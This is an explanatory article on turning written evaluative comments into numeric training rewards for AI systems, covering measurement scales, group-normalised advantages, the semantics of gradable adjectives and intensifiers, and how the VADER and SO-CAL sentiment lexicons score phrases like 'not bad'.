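# Turning evaluative language into numeric rewards: hedges, intensifiers, sarcasm and differences between speakers

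## From a written comment to a reward

People judge an AI system's work in words, writing that an answer is "quite good", a translation is "fine, I suppose", or a program is "brilliant". Most methods for training these systems need numbers, so someone has to choose a value for "good", decide how much higher "very good" should be, and work out how to handle a remark that both praises and complains. These choices affect how the system behaves, because training pushes it towards whatever earns the higher number.

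### Reward, policy and reward model

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. The thermostat receives +1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. This number is the reward, which training is meant to maximize. The policy is the rule for choosing on or off based on the temperature reading. At first the policy chooses at random, but over many trials the choices that led to reward become more frequent.

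*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected cumulative reward, where "expected" means averaged over all chance outcomes. Most of the difficulty in turning words into rewards arises because an average depends on the distances between numbers as well as their order.

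In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, the situation is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer, which usually receives a single reward. No instrument can measure whether an essay is good, so developers ask people to judge. People cannot read every answer that training produces, so developers also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past human judgments what reward a new answer should get.

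### The path of one comment

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, give "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" as a typical piece of feedback. Suppose a user writes this comment about a short program they asked the policy to write. A scorer (a person, a word list or another model) turns the comment into a number, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer can attach the 0.6 directly to that answer, or combine the prompt, answer and score with thousands of others to train a reward model, which then scores answers that no user has seen. Many reward models instead learn from choices between two answers.

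The training algorithm next compares 0.6 with a baseline, often the average reward of the policy's answers to the same prompt. Researchers call the difference the advantage. If the average is 0.4, the advantage is +0.2, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make this answer somewhat more probable. If the average is 0.8, the same friendly comment leads the algorithm to make the answer less probable. In the common set-up, the algorithm applies the same advantage to every word of the answer, so the clear variable names and the slow loop become more or less probable together. The reward no longer contains the user's actual complaint, which was about efficiency, and Luo and colleagues see such losses as a reason to train on the comment itself.

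Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a complete system for turning comments into rewards in a small game. A robot collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and a human teacher, who could see the values, sent it chat messages. A word-list program scored each message between −1 and 1, and the researchers multiplied the result by 30, a factor they chose after trying several. After scaling, "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10. A regression then estimated which colours and shapes explained those scores, and the robot used the estimates to choose its next route. With live teachers, the simplest version of the system earned 34.7% of the best possible score over ten rounds. Pairs of humans earned 44.3%, although the human learners could also see their running score. So a crude conversion can give a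 learner useful information, at least when the task is simple and the teacher wants to teach.

Free comments like these are one of three places where evaluative words enter training. Another is labels that a developer words in advance. Lambert gives a five-point scale on which 5 is "excellent", 4 "good", 3 "okay", 2 "poor" and 1 "very poor". The ratings arrive as numbers, but the rater chose between words, and the developer had decided beforehand that the step from "okay" to "good" equals the step from "good" to "excellent". The third source is other models, which write critiques of an answer and usually finish with a score. Training normally keeps only the score.

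### What the number has to preserve

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate its members still disagreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, two of which matter here, and that each kind permits different arithmetic.

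On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the ranking is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the distances between values are meaningful too, so the only permitted change is to multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the rule Stevens drew from this, that one should use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate numbering is replaced by another. The median remains valid under any renumbering that keeps the order, but the mean does not, and Stevens warned that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

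Statisticians have never fully accepted the rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that the "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results. The dispute matters less for rewards, because standard training averages the numbers either way. The practical issue is whether builders would defend the distances between the numbers they assign.

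A reward may have to preserve four things, including order and distances. Order is enough if the developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, but distances also matter when the policy has to trade a frequent small gain against a rare large one.

The zero point is the third. Zero is a convention on an interval scale, and adding 1 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged when there is a single answer to a fixed prompt. In a conversation that earns a reward at every turn, however, adding 1 favours longer conversations. Zero also matters when a builder wants it to mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable work. Even a comment that sounds neutral may not deserve a zero. Teachers in the game often typed just "top left" or "pink circles", which the word-list program scored as 0 though the teachers plainly meant approval. Sumers and colleagues built a second version that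 scored such messages as +15 and also marked down any feature a message left out. It reached 42.8%, close to the human pairs. They tested the two changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much moving the zero contributed.

The fourth is comparability between people. Suppose one user writes "good" for the best work she has ever seen, and another writes "amazing" for any answer that works. If the first happens to comment on short answers and the second on long ones, a reward model trained on both will learn to reward length. Lambert points out that theorists can avoid some impossibility results about combining preferences by assuming that one person's satisfaction is comparable with another's. A builder who pools raw comment scores makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

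### Okay, good, amazing

Policy A always earns the comment "good", while policy B earns "okay" half the time and "amazing" half the time. Which policy gets the higher average reward depends on the distances between the numbers assigned to these words. Here are three ways to number the words, with each policy's average reward.

| Values for okay, good, amazing | Policy A | Policy B | Training favours |
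|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | A |

All three numberings rank the words in the same order, and the users' comments are the same in each case. Only the distances between the numbers differ, and they determine whether the system becomes dependable or erratic but occasionally brilliant.

The general rule is short. Write *o*, *g* and *a* for the three values and let policy B earn "amazing" with probability *p*. Its average is *o* + *p*(*a* − *o*), which exceeds *g* exactly when

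*p* > (*g* − *o*) / (*a* − *o*).

The right-hand side is a break-even chance. It is one half for the first numbering, one third for the second and three quarters for the third. A builder can therefore ask people about the distances by asking how likely "amazing" would have to be before they gave up a guaranteed "good" for a gamble between "amazing" and "okay". Someone who wants ideas for a party might accept one chance in three, but someone who wants a tax return probably would not. The idea goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. Lambert describes that theory as the theoretical justification for reward functions, but cautions that real preferences drift and often break its assumptions.

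*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes learning from only the order of rewards, to avoid picking specific values. But *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes that one cannot simply add up rewards without distances, so comparing policies requires something other than the average. One candidate is to count how often B's comment beats A's. In the example that happens with probability *p*, so B comes out ahead when *p* exceeds one half, which is the same break-even chance that equal spacing gives. Comparing by order spares the builder from writing down a distance, but here it has the same effect as choosing equal distances, whatever distances the users would have given.

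### Rewards measured against a group

Many current systems do not use raw rewards. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, typically between 4 and 16, and each receives a reward *r*. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves it alone.

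The original numbers still matter after this rescaling. It removes some differences between raters, but only when the same rater has scored the whole group. If that rater's scores are all one point too high, the subtraction removes the extra point, and if they are all twice as spread out, the division removes the factor of two. Suppose instead that four equally good answers are each worth 2, and a generous rater who adds one point scores only the first two. The rewards are 3, 3, 2, 2 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, so the difference in generosity alone produces a full-strength training signal. If the generous rater added only a tenth of a point, the advantages would be exactly the same, because the division stretches any spread to a standard size.

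A user who comments on an answer has normally seen only that one, so there is no group of scores to normalise. Builders therefore use a reward model to score a group of answers. The same scorer then rates every answer in the group, but any differences between raters that were mistaken for differences between answers in the reward model's training data still affect its scores.

Uneven spacing survives even with a single rater. Suppose one person calls four answers "okay", "good", "good" and "amazing". The three numberings from before give these advantages:

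| Values for okay, good, amazing | "okay" | each "good" | "amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.15 | −0.23 | +1.61 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | −1.67 | +0.33 | +1.00 |

Depending on the numbering, training discourages the answers that the rater called good, ignores them or encourages them.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, respond by discarding the distances. Their method ranks the group and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. They tested it on summarising and chat with three sizes of the open model Qwen3, using scores from a reward model. In the summarising run with the largest model, GOPO took only 100 steps to match the reward GRPO reached on held-out prompts by the end of its training. This is decent evidence that reward-model distances contain a good deal of noise. It is weaker evidence about words, because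 even spacing still assumes particular distances and because comments produce many ties, which reward-model scores rarely do. The formula gives every answer its own rank, so the two "good" answers above would receive +0.67 and −0.67 unless the builder averages tied ranks.

Dividing by the spread creates a problem when a reward is an average over several people. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation systems in which an answer's reward reflects how many people named the recommended item. If one answer in a group matches an item that only one of 40 people named, and the others match nothing, that answer gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with averaged rewards went out of control, but a similar set-up with a limit on length trained normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case. Some developers skip the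 division, a variant called Dr. GRPO. One person's vote then has only a small effect, but a rater who uses a wide range of scores again has more influence than one who stays near the middle.

Subtracting the mean also erases the zero point. If three answers are "very poor" and the fourth is "poor", the fourth gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces it. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below a fixed score for minimally correct work. Models trained this way on coding did better than GRPO models on mathematics, and those trained on mathematics did better on coding. The argument for this method applies to tasks with a right answer. For matters of taste, rewarding the least bad answer may be harmless or even useful. Lambert observes that models can learn from well-labelled comparisons in which every answer is wrong. Setting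 a floor also requires choosing which word marks it, and "okay" is not an obvious choice if polite users write "okay" when they mean "no".

### The decisions, in order

A builder who starts from comments and wants a reward faces roughly these decisions. The order matters because later steps cannot repair earlier ones.

1. Which properties must the number keep? The training method largely settles this. Picking the best of several answers needs only order, averaging needs distances, a floor or a reward at every turn needs a zero, and pooling several people's scores needs comparability.
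2. Which words will the system collect, and who judges which answers? With group normalisation, one person should judge a whole group wherever that is affordable.
3. Which part of a comment is the verdict? Doubt, politeness and sarcasm all need attention before any word gets a value, and so does the standard that the speaker had in mind for "good".
4. What does the scoring: fixed rules, a trained model, or a general language model with instructions?
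5. How far apart do the values lie? The break-even question gives a way to ask users instead of accepting 1, 2, 3 by default.
6. How should scores from different people be brought into line? This has to happen before a reward model learns from them.
7. What would reveal a mistake? Average reward will rise under a bad numbering too, so the builder needs a separate check on whether people prefer the new answers.

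## What good, very good and not bad say about degree

A builder cannot give "good" a numeric value without knowing what standard the speaker had in mind. Linguists have a fairly settled account of how such standards work. They class "good" as a gradable adjective because, like "tall" or "expensive" but unlike "atomic", it can apply to a greater or lesser degree.

### Degrees and thresholds

Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, analyse a gradable adjective as a way of measuring. "Expensive" links a thing to a degree on a scale of cost, but the word has no fixed place on that scale. To call something expensive is to claim that its cost reaches a threshold, and the threshold depends on a comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker is judging it. For "good" the account comes to this:

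"*x* is good" is true when *q*(*x*) ≥ θ(*C*),

where *q*(*x*) is the quality of *x*, *C* is the comparison class and θ(*C*) is the threshold for that class. In ordinary cases Kennedy and McNally take the threshold to be a norm or average for the class. Their example is the Mars Pathfinder mission. Among missions to outer space it was not expensive, since it cost little by NASA's standards. Among things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes, it was very expensive indeed.

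The comparison class also shifts in comments on an AI system's work. Suppose a user calls the first version of an essay "good", asks for a revision, and calls the revision "good" too. She probably meant good for a first draft and then good for a finished essay, which are different degrees of quality. A scorer that gives both comments 0.6 records no improvement, and a policy that revised the essay thoroughly gets no more reward than one that changed only the title. People sometimes name the class ("good for a first draft"), but they usually leave it out, so the scorer needs the request and the stage of the work as input along with the comment.

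### Scales with and without ends

"Completely correct" is ordinary English, but "completely good" is not. Kennedy and McNally explain contrasts like this by whether the adjective's scale has endpoints. "Completely" puts a thing at the maximum, so it needs a scale that has one. Opposites such as "famous" and "unknown" share a scale but order it in opposite directions, so the bottom of the scale for "famous" is the top for "unknown". Trying "completely" with both words therefore shows which ends the scale has.

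| Ends of the scale | "Completely" fits | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither word | tall, short |
| minimum only | the negative word | famous, unknown |
| maximum only | the positive word | safe, dangerous |
| both | both words | visible, invisible |

By this test, "good" has an open scale, like "tall", because a better essay is always possible. "Correct" and "complete" have a maximum, so a sum that is already correct cannot be made more correct.

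The ends of a scale matter because the threshold is usually at one of them. A rod is straight only if it has no bend at all, and bent if it has any, whatever other rods are like. "Correct" seems to work like "straight", and "buggy" like "bent", since one bug is enough to make code buggy. So "the code is correct" means much the same for a student exercise and a bank's payment system, while "the code is good" does not. People do use such words loosely, as when they call a large theatre empty though a handful of people have turned up. Kennedy and McNally treat these remarks as strictly false but close enough to true, where how close is enough depends on the context.

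A scale with two ends also lets the builder compare distances. "Half full" means that the glass is as far from full as from empty, which only makes sense if the scale has both ends. "Half finished" is therefore a rough measurement on an interval scale, unlike "fairly good". This measurement can still be ambiguous. Half-cooked meat may be underdone throughout, or half of it may be done. Similarly, a half-finished program may have a sketch of every function or working versions of half of them, and both would score 0.5.

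Word lists that give "totally" or "completely" the top score will also make errors, because both words have a second use that means little more than "very". One cannot say that a line is totally straight but could be straighter, whereas someone can be totally intrigued by bowling and know someone who is even more intrigued. "Totally" in "totally great" has this weaker meaning too.

### How a listener finds the threshold

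A listener who hears "good" has to work out the threshold for the word. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a probabilistic model in which the listener infers the threshold and the thing's degree together. The listener does this by knowing what things in the class are usually like and that speakers choose words worth the effort of saying.

*Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a version small enough to work by hand. Books cost from $2 to $30, with middling prices the most common. The speaker can call a book "expensive" or stay silent, and speaking costs one unit of effort. Write *F* for the share of books priced at or above the threshold. A hearer who takes "expensive" literally rules out all the cheaper books, which multiplies the probability of each remaining price by 1/*F*. The speaker weighs this gain in information against the effort. With the chapter's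 settings, the chance that the speaker calls a qualifying book expensive works out as

1 / (1 + *e*²*F*²).

If the threshold were $2, every book would qualify and the word would be uninformative, so the speaker would use it only 12% of the time. With a threshold of $30 the speaker would use it for 98% of qualifying books, but only one book in twenty qualifies. The listener multiplies the two factors, *F* and the chance of speaking, for each possible threshold. A threshold of $2 gets 0.12, $22 gets 0.18 and $30 gets 0.05. The likeliest threshold is $22, very narrowly ahead of $18. Averaging over all the thresholds gives the listener's new beliefs about the price:

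| Price | Before the comment | After "expensive" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | 1% |
| $6 | 10% | 2% |
| $10 | 15% | 6% |
| $14 | 20% | 12% |
| $18 | 20% | 18% |
| $22 | 15% | 22% |
| $26 | 10% | 23% |
| $30 | 5% | 16% |

The expected price rises from $16 to about $21. The book still has about a one in five chance of costing less than the average, so the listener has learned something, but not much.

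The same calculation works for marks out of 100. If first drafts range from 2 to 30 and published essays range from 62 to 90, with the same shape of distribution, then a draft called "good" has an expected mark of about 21 and a published essay called "good" about 81. The word moves the estimate by 5 marks, while the comparison class moves it by 60. These numbers are invented and real classes overlap more, but a scorer that uses only the word could easily be ignoring the larger part of the evidence.

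The listener may also have to infer the comparison class. *Fixing free parameters* suggests that if John is a gymnast and someone calls him tall, the listener will probably conclude that he is tall for a gymnast and short compared with people in general. If he is a basketball player, "tall" more likely means tall for a person. The listener's knowledge of the group determines which reading is plausible. A scorer could interpret "good" in the same way when it describes a limerick or a legal brief, given some estimate of how good limericks and briefs usually are.

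Linguists disagree about how widely this kind of inference applies. The slides of *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* contrast it with the view that when a scale has an end, convention sets the threshold there. Both sides agree that "good" needs a comparison class, but they differ on words like "correct". If convention fixes the threshold, "correct" means free of errors even where nearly every answer has a few. If listeners infer the threshold, it might be lower in a field where flawless answers are rare, and a builder would have to check what users in that field mean by the word.

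### What "very" and "extremely" add

Kennedy and McNally adopt an older proposal by the linguist Ewan Klein that "very expensive" means roughly "expensive for an expensive thing". The listener finds a new norm among the things that already count as expensive. If the first threshold for the books above is their average price, $16, then the expensive books cost $22 on average, and a very expensive book costs more than $22.

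"Very" therefore adds a different amount in different classes. "Very expensive" raises the price threshold far more for space projects than for airport coffees. Adding a fixed 0.2 to a score for every "very" makes sense only if quality varies equally widely in every kind of task, but one-line factual answers may vary far less than short stories do.

"Very" can even weaken a claim when it modifies a word whose threshold is at the end of a scale. A very empty restaurant has a few diners in it, as Kennedy and McNally point out, whereas an empty one strictly has none. "A very complete answer" may likewise allow for a gap or two, in which case it should score below "a complete answer".

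Klein's proposal does not explain why "phenomenally expensive" sounds stronger than "very expensive". Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, suggest that much of the difference comes from the effort of using the word. In their model, intensifiers have no literal meaning and each phrase has its own threshold. When a speaker makes the effort to use a long or unusual word, the listener infers that the degree is unusual too. In the bookshop calculation, raising the effort of saying the word from one unit to two raises the expected price from about $21 to about $24 and the most likely threshold from $22 to $26.

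Bennett and Goodman tested the idea on 40 intensifiers. In one experiment, 29 people guessed the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions such as "extremely expensive". Longer and rarer intensifiers led to higher guesses, by about 9% for each extra syllable and about 13% for each tenfold drop in frequency. In another experiment, 27 people ranked phrases containing "old", "expensive", "beautiful" or "tall" by strength, and they also tended to rank phrases with longer and rarer intensifiers as stronger.

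The pattern is too weak to serve as a scoring rule. Length and frequency together explained 1.5% of the variation in the price guesses and 18% in the rankings. The first figure is low partly because people disagree about prices and laptops cost more than coffee makers, but even the second leaves most of the variation unexplained. The study is also correlational. Words for extreme degrees may be rare because extreme things are rare, though Bennett and Goodman note that this explains the words' length less easily than their frequency. British and American speakers also use some words, such as "quite", differently.

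If rarity makes an intensifier stronger, the word should weaken as it becomes popular. For example, "terribly" no longer has much to do with terror, and "awfully good" is mild praise. Bennett and Goodman compared different words at one time rather than following any word over the years, so their results are consistent with this idea but don't test it. The possibility is reason enough to remeasure the values from time to time in a system that collects comments over several years, because with a fixed value for "amazing", growing use of the word would look like an improvement in the policy.

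### When "good" suggests "not great"

A reader who sees "good" in a review may infer that the work was not excellent, since the reviewer would otherwise have written "excellent". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, in which a listener concludes that a stronger word does not apply because the speaker could have used it but didn't. This inference is not part of the literal meaning of "good", since a speaker can say "it was good, in fact it was excellent" without contradiction.

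In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) give "good" as an example of a word that does not tend to suggest "not excellent", whereas "likely" does tend to suggest "not certain". They gathered 152 adjective items from three earlier experiments, in which about 40 people per item answered questions such as whether Mary, who says that a problem is hard, thinks it is not unsolvable. At least half the people answered yes for only 37 of the items.

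*Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* describes a test of 43 scales in which the rate of scalar inference varied from 4% to almost 100%. How far apart the two words are in meaning helps to predict the rate, as does whether the stronger word marks the end of its scale. "Certain" marks an end and "excellent" does not, which fits the contrast between "likely" and "good".

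What "good" says about degree also depends on the setting. Lin and colleagues remark that someone might call a film "good" one day and "awesome" another while thinking of it as 7 out of 10 both times. They cite evidence that listeners contrast two words more sharply when both are in view. On a rating form like Lambert's, where "excellent" is printed next to "good", a rater who ticks "good" has seen "excellent" and not chosen it. A user typing freely may never have considered it. A typed "good" should therefore cover a wider range of quality than a ticked one and extend higher, so a builder who gives both the same value will probably undervalue some excellent work.

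### "Not bad"

On the threshold account, "good" and "bad" each have their own threshold, and much of what people judge falls between the two. Negation therefore can't be handled by reversing the score. If "bad" is −0.6, reversal puts "not bad" at +0.6, on or near "good", but something that is not bad may not be good either.

Kennedy and McNally use "dry" to illustrate the gap that can lie between opposites. A region that is not dry need not be wet, because its climate may be middling. Glasses that are not dry are wet, because any moisture on a surface makes it wet. "Bad" works like "dry" applied to a region, so "not bad" rules out the lower part of the scale and leaves everything from mediocre to superb. "Not incorrect" works more like "not dry" applied to glasses and comes close to "correct", so one rule for "not" cannot handle both phrases.

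People usually mean something narrower by "not bad" than the phrase literally allows. "Good" is shorter, so a speaker who says "not bad" instead presumably has a reason. She may find the work acceptable but no better, she may have expected much worse, or she may be praising by understatement. Reasoning about effort, as in Bennett and Goodman's model, suggests that the longer phrase signals something out of the ordinary, but not whether it is better or worse than "good". This is only a theoretical argument, because their experiments covered no negated phrases. A builder can find out directly by asking a sample of users to place "okay", "not bad" and "good" on one scale for the same kind of task. If the answers fall into two clusters, an average between them would match what almost none of the users mean.

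Adding "I think" changes none of this, since it marks the speaker's doubt and leaves the degree where it was.

### Language models and the strength of adjectives

If a language model already encodes which words are stronger, a builder might not need to ask people about every word. Researchers began testing this in about 2020, at first by looking inside the models. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, subtracted the list for "good" from the list for "perfect" to get a direction of increasing strength, then ranked other adjectives by how closely their lists pointed in that direction. They also built the direction from many word pairs at once.

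The best version ordered 65% of English adjective pairs correctly in one dataset and 92% in a smaller one. Results were mostly lower in French, Spanish and Greek. Always ranking the rarer word as stronger got 58% and 75% of pairs right on the same English datasets. This agrees with Bennett and Goodman's finding and suggests that frequency alone accounts for a fair part of what such tests measure.

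Lin and colleagues later tested whether models assigned a higher probability to "good but not awesome" than to "awesome but not good", and adapted the test for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 ordered 67%, 74% and 85% of word pairs correctly in three datasets. Google's much smaller Flan-T5-xl did about as well on two of them. The highest figures came from the dataset without ties, so some of the errors in the other two involve words that human annotators had marked as equally strong.

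Knowing the order of the words did not make GPT-4 good at the inferences people draw from it. GPT-4 answered "no" at least 90% of the time on the 152 implicature items. When asked whether "likely" suggested "not certain", it replied that the speaker could still believe the outcome was certain. That is logically correct, but most people take "likely" to suggest "not certain". Because most people's answer was "no" on 115 of the items, Lin and colleagues used a measure that gives the "yes" items as a group the same weight as the "no" items. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.70, a simple statistical baseline 0.71, and Flan-T5-xxl 0.82.

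Those models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what a current model can do. Both tests are still worth running separately on whatever model a builder plans to use, because a model can pass one and fail the other. But a model can rank "good" below "awesome" without knowing how far apart they are, and even perfect scores on both tests wouldn't show whether it knows that distance or what "good" means for a first draft.

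### What a comment leaves open

Suppose a user writes of a program, "The code is correct and the documentation is very good for a first pass. The naming isn't bad." These words imply that the code has no errors the user noticed or cared about, that the documentation is well above the usual first pass, and that the naming is not in the bad range. Within a single comparison class, anything very good is also good, and anything good is also not bad, but the reverse implications don't hold. The words alone therefore give a scorer lower limits on quality, and only within one class at a time.

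To assign a number, a builder needs to know what first-pass documentation is usually like, and can find out by having people grade a sample of ordinary outputs for each kind of task. The grades give the kind of distribution that the bookshop calculation started from. It is unclear from the comment which standard the user applied to the naming. If she judged it as finished professional work, "isn't bad" may describe better work than "very good for a first pass" does, although every word list would rank "very good" higher.

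## Scoring comments with word lists and fixed rules

The simplest way to score "very good for a first pass" is to look up "good" in a list of word values and adjust its value for "very". Programs that do this come from sentiment analysis, the automatic measurement of how positive or negative a text is. They ignore the comparison class ("for a first pass"), but they are worth knowing in detail because anyone can follow the whole calculation and see where it fails.

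### How VADER scores a sentence

*VADER* (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning; Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a program for scoring social media posts. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons, and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 to +4. They dropped any with an average of zero or widely scattered ratings, which left about 7,500. The average rating was 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

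Raters had to give the value they thought "most other people" would choose. Pilot tests had shown that wording the instructions this way brought the answers closer together without changing the averages much. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the released word list also records the spread of each word's ratings, but the program doesn't use it. Because raters were estimating other people's answers, the recorded spread probably understates how much people differ.

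The Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a library for the programming language Python, includes a version of VADER. Its code, published by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, goes through these steps:

1. Look up the value of each word. A word that is not in the list counts as 0.
2. Check the three words before it for degree words. "Very" and its like move the value 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" and its like move it 0.293 closer. The effect is 5% or 10% smaller if other words come between.
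3. If one of those three words is a negation such as "not" or "never", multiply the value by −0.74.
4. If the sentence contains "but", halve every value before it and multiply every value after it by 1.5.
5. Add up the values to get a total, *s*. Each exclamation mark, up to four, pushes *s* a further 0.292 from zero.
6. Report *s* / √(*s*² + 15), which always lies between −1 and 1.

For "The code is good", *s* is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √(1.9² + 15) = 0.440. "Very good" raises *s* to 2.193 and the score to 0.493. "Not good" gives 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406 and a score of −0.341. "Bad" has a value of −2.5, so "not bad" gives 1.85 and a score of 0.431, which is almost the same as the score for "good", though the two phrases mean different things.

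"Extremely" and "quite" are on the same list of degree words as "very", so "extremely good" and "quite good" score 0.493, the same as "very good". "I think" has no effect because neither word has a value, so "I think the code is good" scores 0.440.

The figure of 0.293 comes from an experiment in which Hutto and Gilbert wrote six to ten variants of each of 30 tweets and asked 30 people to rate them. Adding a degree word changed the rating by 0.293 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.227 to 0.360. This is good evidence about the average, but it doesn't show that every degree word has the same effect. The program also simplifies their findings on punctuation. The first exclamation mark added 0.291 to the rating, the second 0.215 and the third 0.208, but the code adds 0.292 each time. "Good!!!" therefore scores 0.583, about three quarters of the way from "good" to "great", which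 scores 0.625. If a fourth mark follows the same word, the code no longer recognises the word, and "good!!!!" scores 0.

The last step changes the distances between word scores, and training on average rewards depends on those distances. Take one policy that always earns "good" and another that earns "okay" half the time and "great" half the time. On the raw word values the second policy wins, with an average of 2.0 against 1.9. On the final scores the first wins, by 0.440 to 0.426. To match the first policy, the second would have to earn "great" about 45% of the time on the raw values and about 54% of the time on the final scores. A comment in the code describes the 15 in the formula as approximating the largest total one would expect, and nobody chose it with this trade-off in mind.

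Because the program adds values together, it also rewards length. The highest score for a single word with no emphasis is 0.718. Calling the code good, the tests good and the documentation good gives a total of 5.7 and a score of 0.827.

VADER works well for its intended purpose. On about 4,200 tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average of 20 human ratings, compared with 0.888 for a typical individual rater. It beat individual raters at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, with an accuracy measure of 0.96 against 0.84. The rules helped less than the word values did. When Hutto and Gilbert added the same rules to other word lists and to trained classifiers, correlations rose by 5.2% on average and accuracy by 2.1%. But these tests are a poor guide to how well VADER would work as a source of rewards, because sorting requires only the sign of the score, and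 a correlation across tweets ranging from fury to delight can be high even if the program does not distinguish "fine" from "good".

### Where the rules misfire

Some of the errors are bugs. "Somewhat bad" correctly scores closer to zero than "bad", but the NLTK code handles "kind of" in a separate branch because it is two words. That branch subtracts 0.293 whether the value is positive or negative. "It is bad" therefore scores −0.542, while "It is kind of bad" scores −0.585, the same as "It is very bad".

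Another bug affects repeated words. To find a word's neighbours, the program searches for the first place where the word occurs. In "The code is good. The tests are not good", it checks the words before the first "good" both times and misses the "not". The comment scores 0.700, well above the score for "great". The program's own rules, applied correctly, would give about 0.13.

"Pretty bad" fails for a different reason. "Pretty" is missing from the list of degree words, so the program treats it as an ordinary word meaning "attractive". If it had the same value as "good", the total for "pretty bad" would be −0.6 and the score −0.15, far milder than the score for "bad". A builder who notices the error can fix it by moving "pretty" from one list to the other.

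The most serious errors for someone building rewards occur when the program works as intended. One example is the comment "The summary is okay, but a good one would be shorter." The rule for "but" halves the 0.9 for "okay" and raises the 1.9 for "good" to 2.85. The total is 3.3 and the score is 0.649, so this mild complaint scores higher than "great" does, even though "good" describes a summary that the policy didn't write. The same rule works well on Hutto and Gilbert's example, which says that the food is great but the service is horrible. That sentence scores −0.494, or +0.660 with its two halves swapped. People often put their main point after "but", though in comments on someone's work the second half is often a suggestion, and suggestions tend to contain positive words.

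### Percentages and shifts in SO-CAL

The Semantic Orientation CALculator (SO-CAL) treats both degree words and negation differently. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues built it for product and film reviews and describe it in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). Its lexicon has about 5,000 words, which a native speaker rated from −5 to +5 and three other researchers checked.

In SO-CAL, a degree word changes the score of the word it modifies by a percentage. "Slightly" takes off 50%, "somewhat" 30% and "pretty" 10%, while "really" adds 15%, "very" 25% and "extraordinarily" 50%. "Good" scores 3, so "very good" scores 3.75 and "really very good" about 4.3. Because the change is a percentage, the same degree word changes a strong word's score by more points than a weak word's. Taboada and colleagues argue that "truly" should add more to "fantastic" than to "okay", which could be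 true without the increase being strictly proportional. They set the percentages by judgment.

For negation, SO-CAL shifts a word's value 4 points towards the opposite sign, because simply reversing the sign fails badly for strong words. Reversing "excellent" (+5) gives −5, the value of "atrocious", but something that is not excellent may still be decent. A shift of 4 gives +1. The table compares the two programs. Its SO-CAL values omit a final step, in which the program multiplies every negative value by 1.5 to offset people's general preference for positive words.

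| Comment | VADER | SO-CAL |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.625 | 4 |
| very good | 0.493 | 3.75 |
| good | 0.440 | 3 |
| not bad | 0.431 | 1 |
| not great | −0.510 | 0 |
| not very good | −0.386 | −0.25 |
| not good | −0.341 | −1 |
| bad | −0.542 | −3 |

VADER scores "not great" well below "not good" because it negates a word by multiplying its score by −0.74, and "great" has a higher score than "good". This order is logically wrong, since anything that is not good is also not great. "Not okay", the harshest of the three if taken literally, gets the mildest score, −0.169. SO-CAL gets the order right and also scores "not bad" well below "good".

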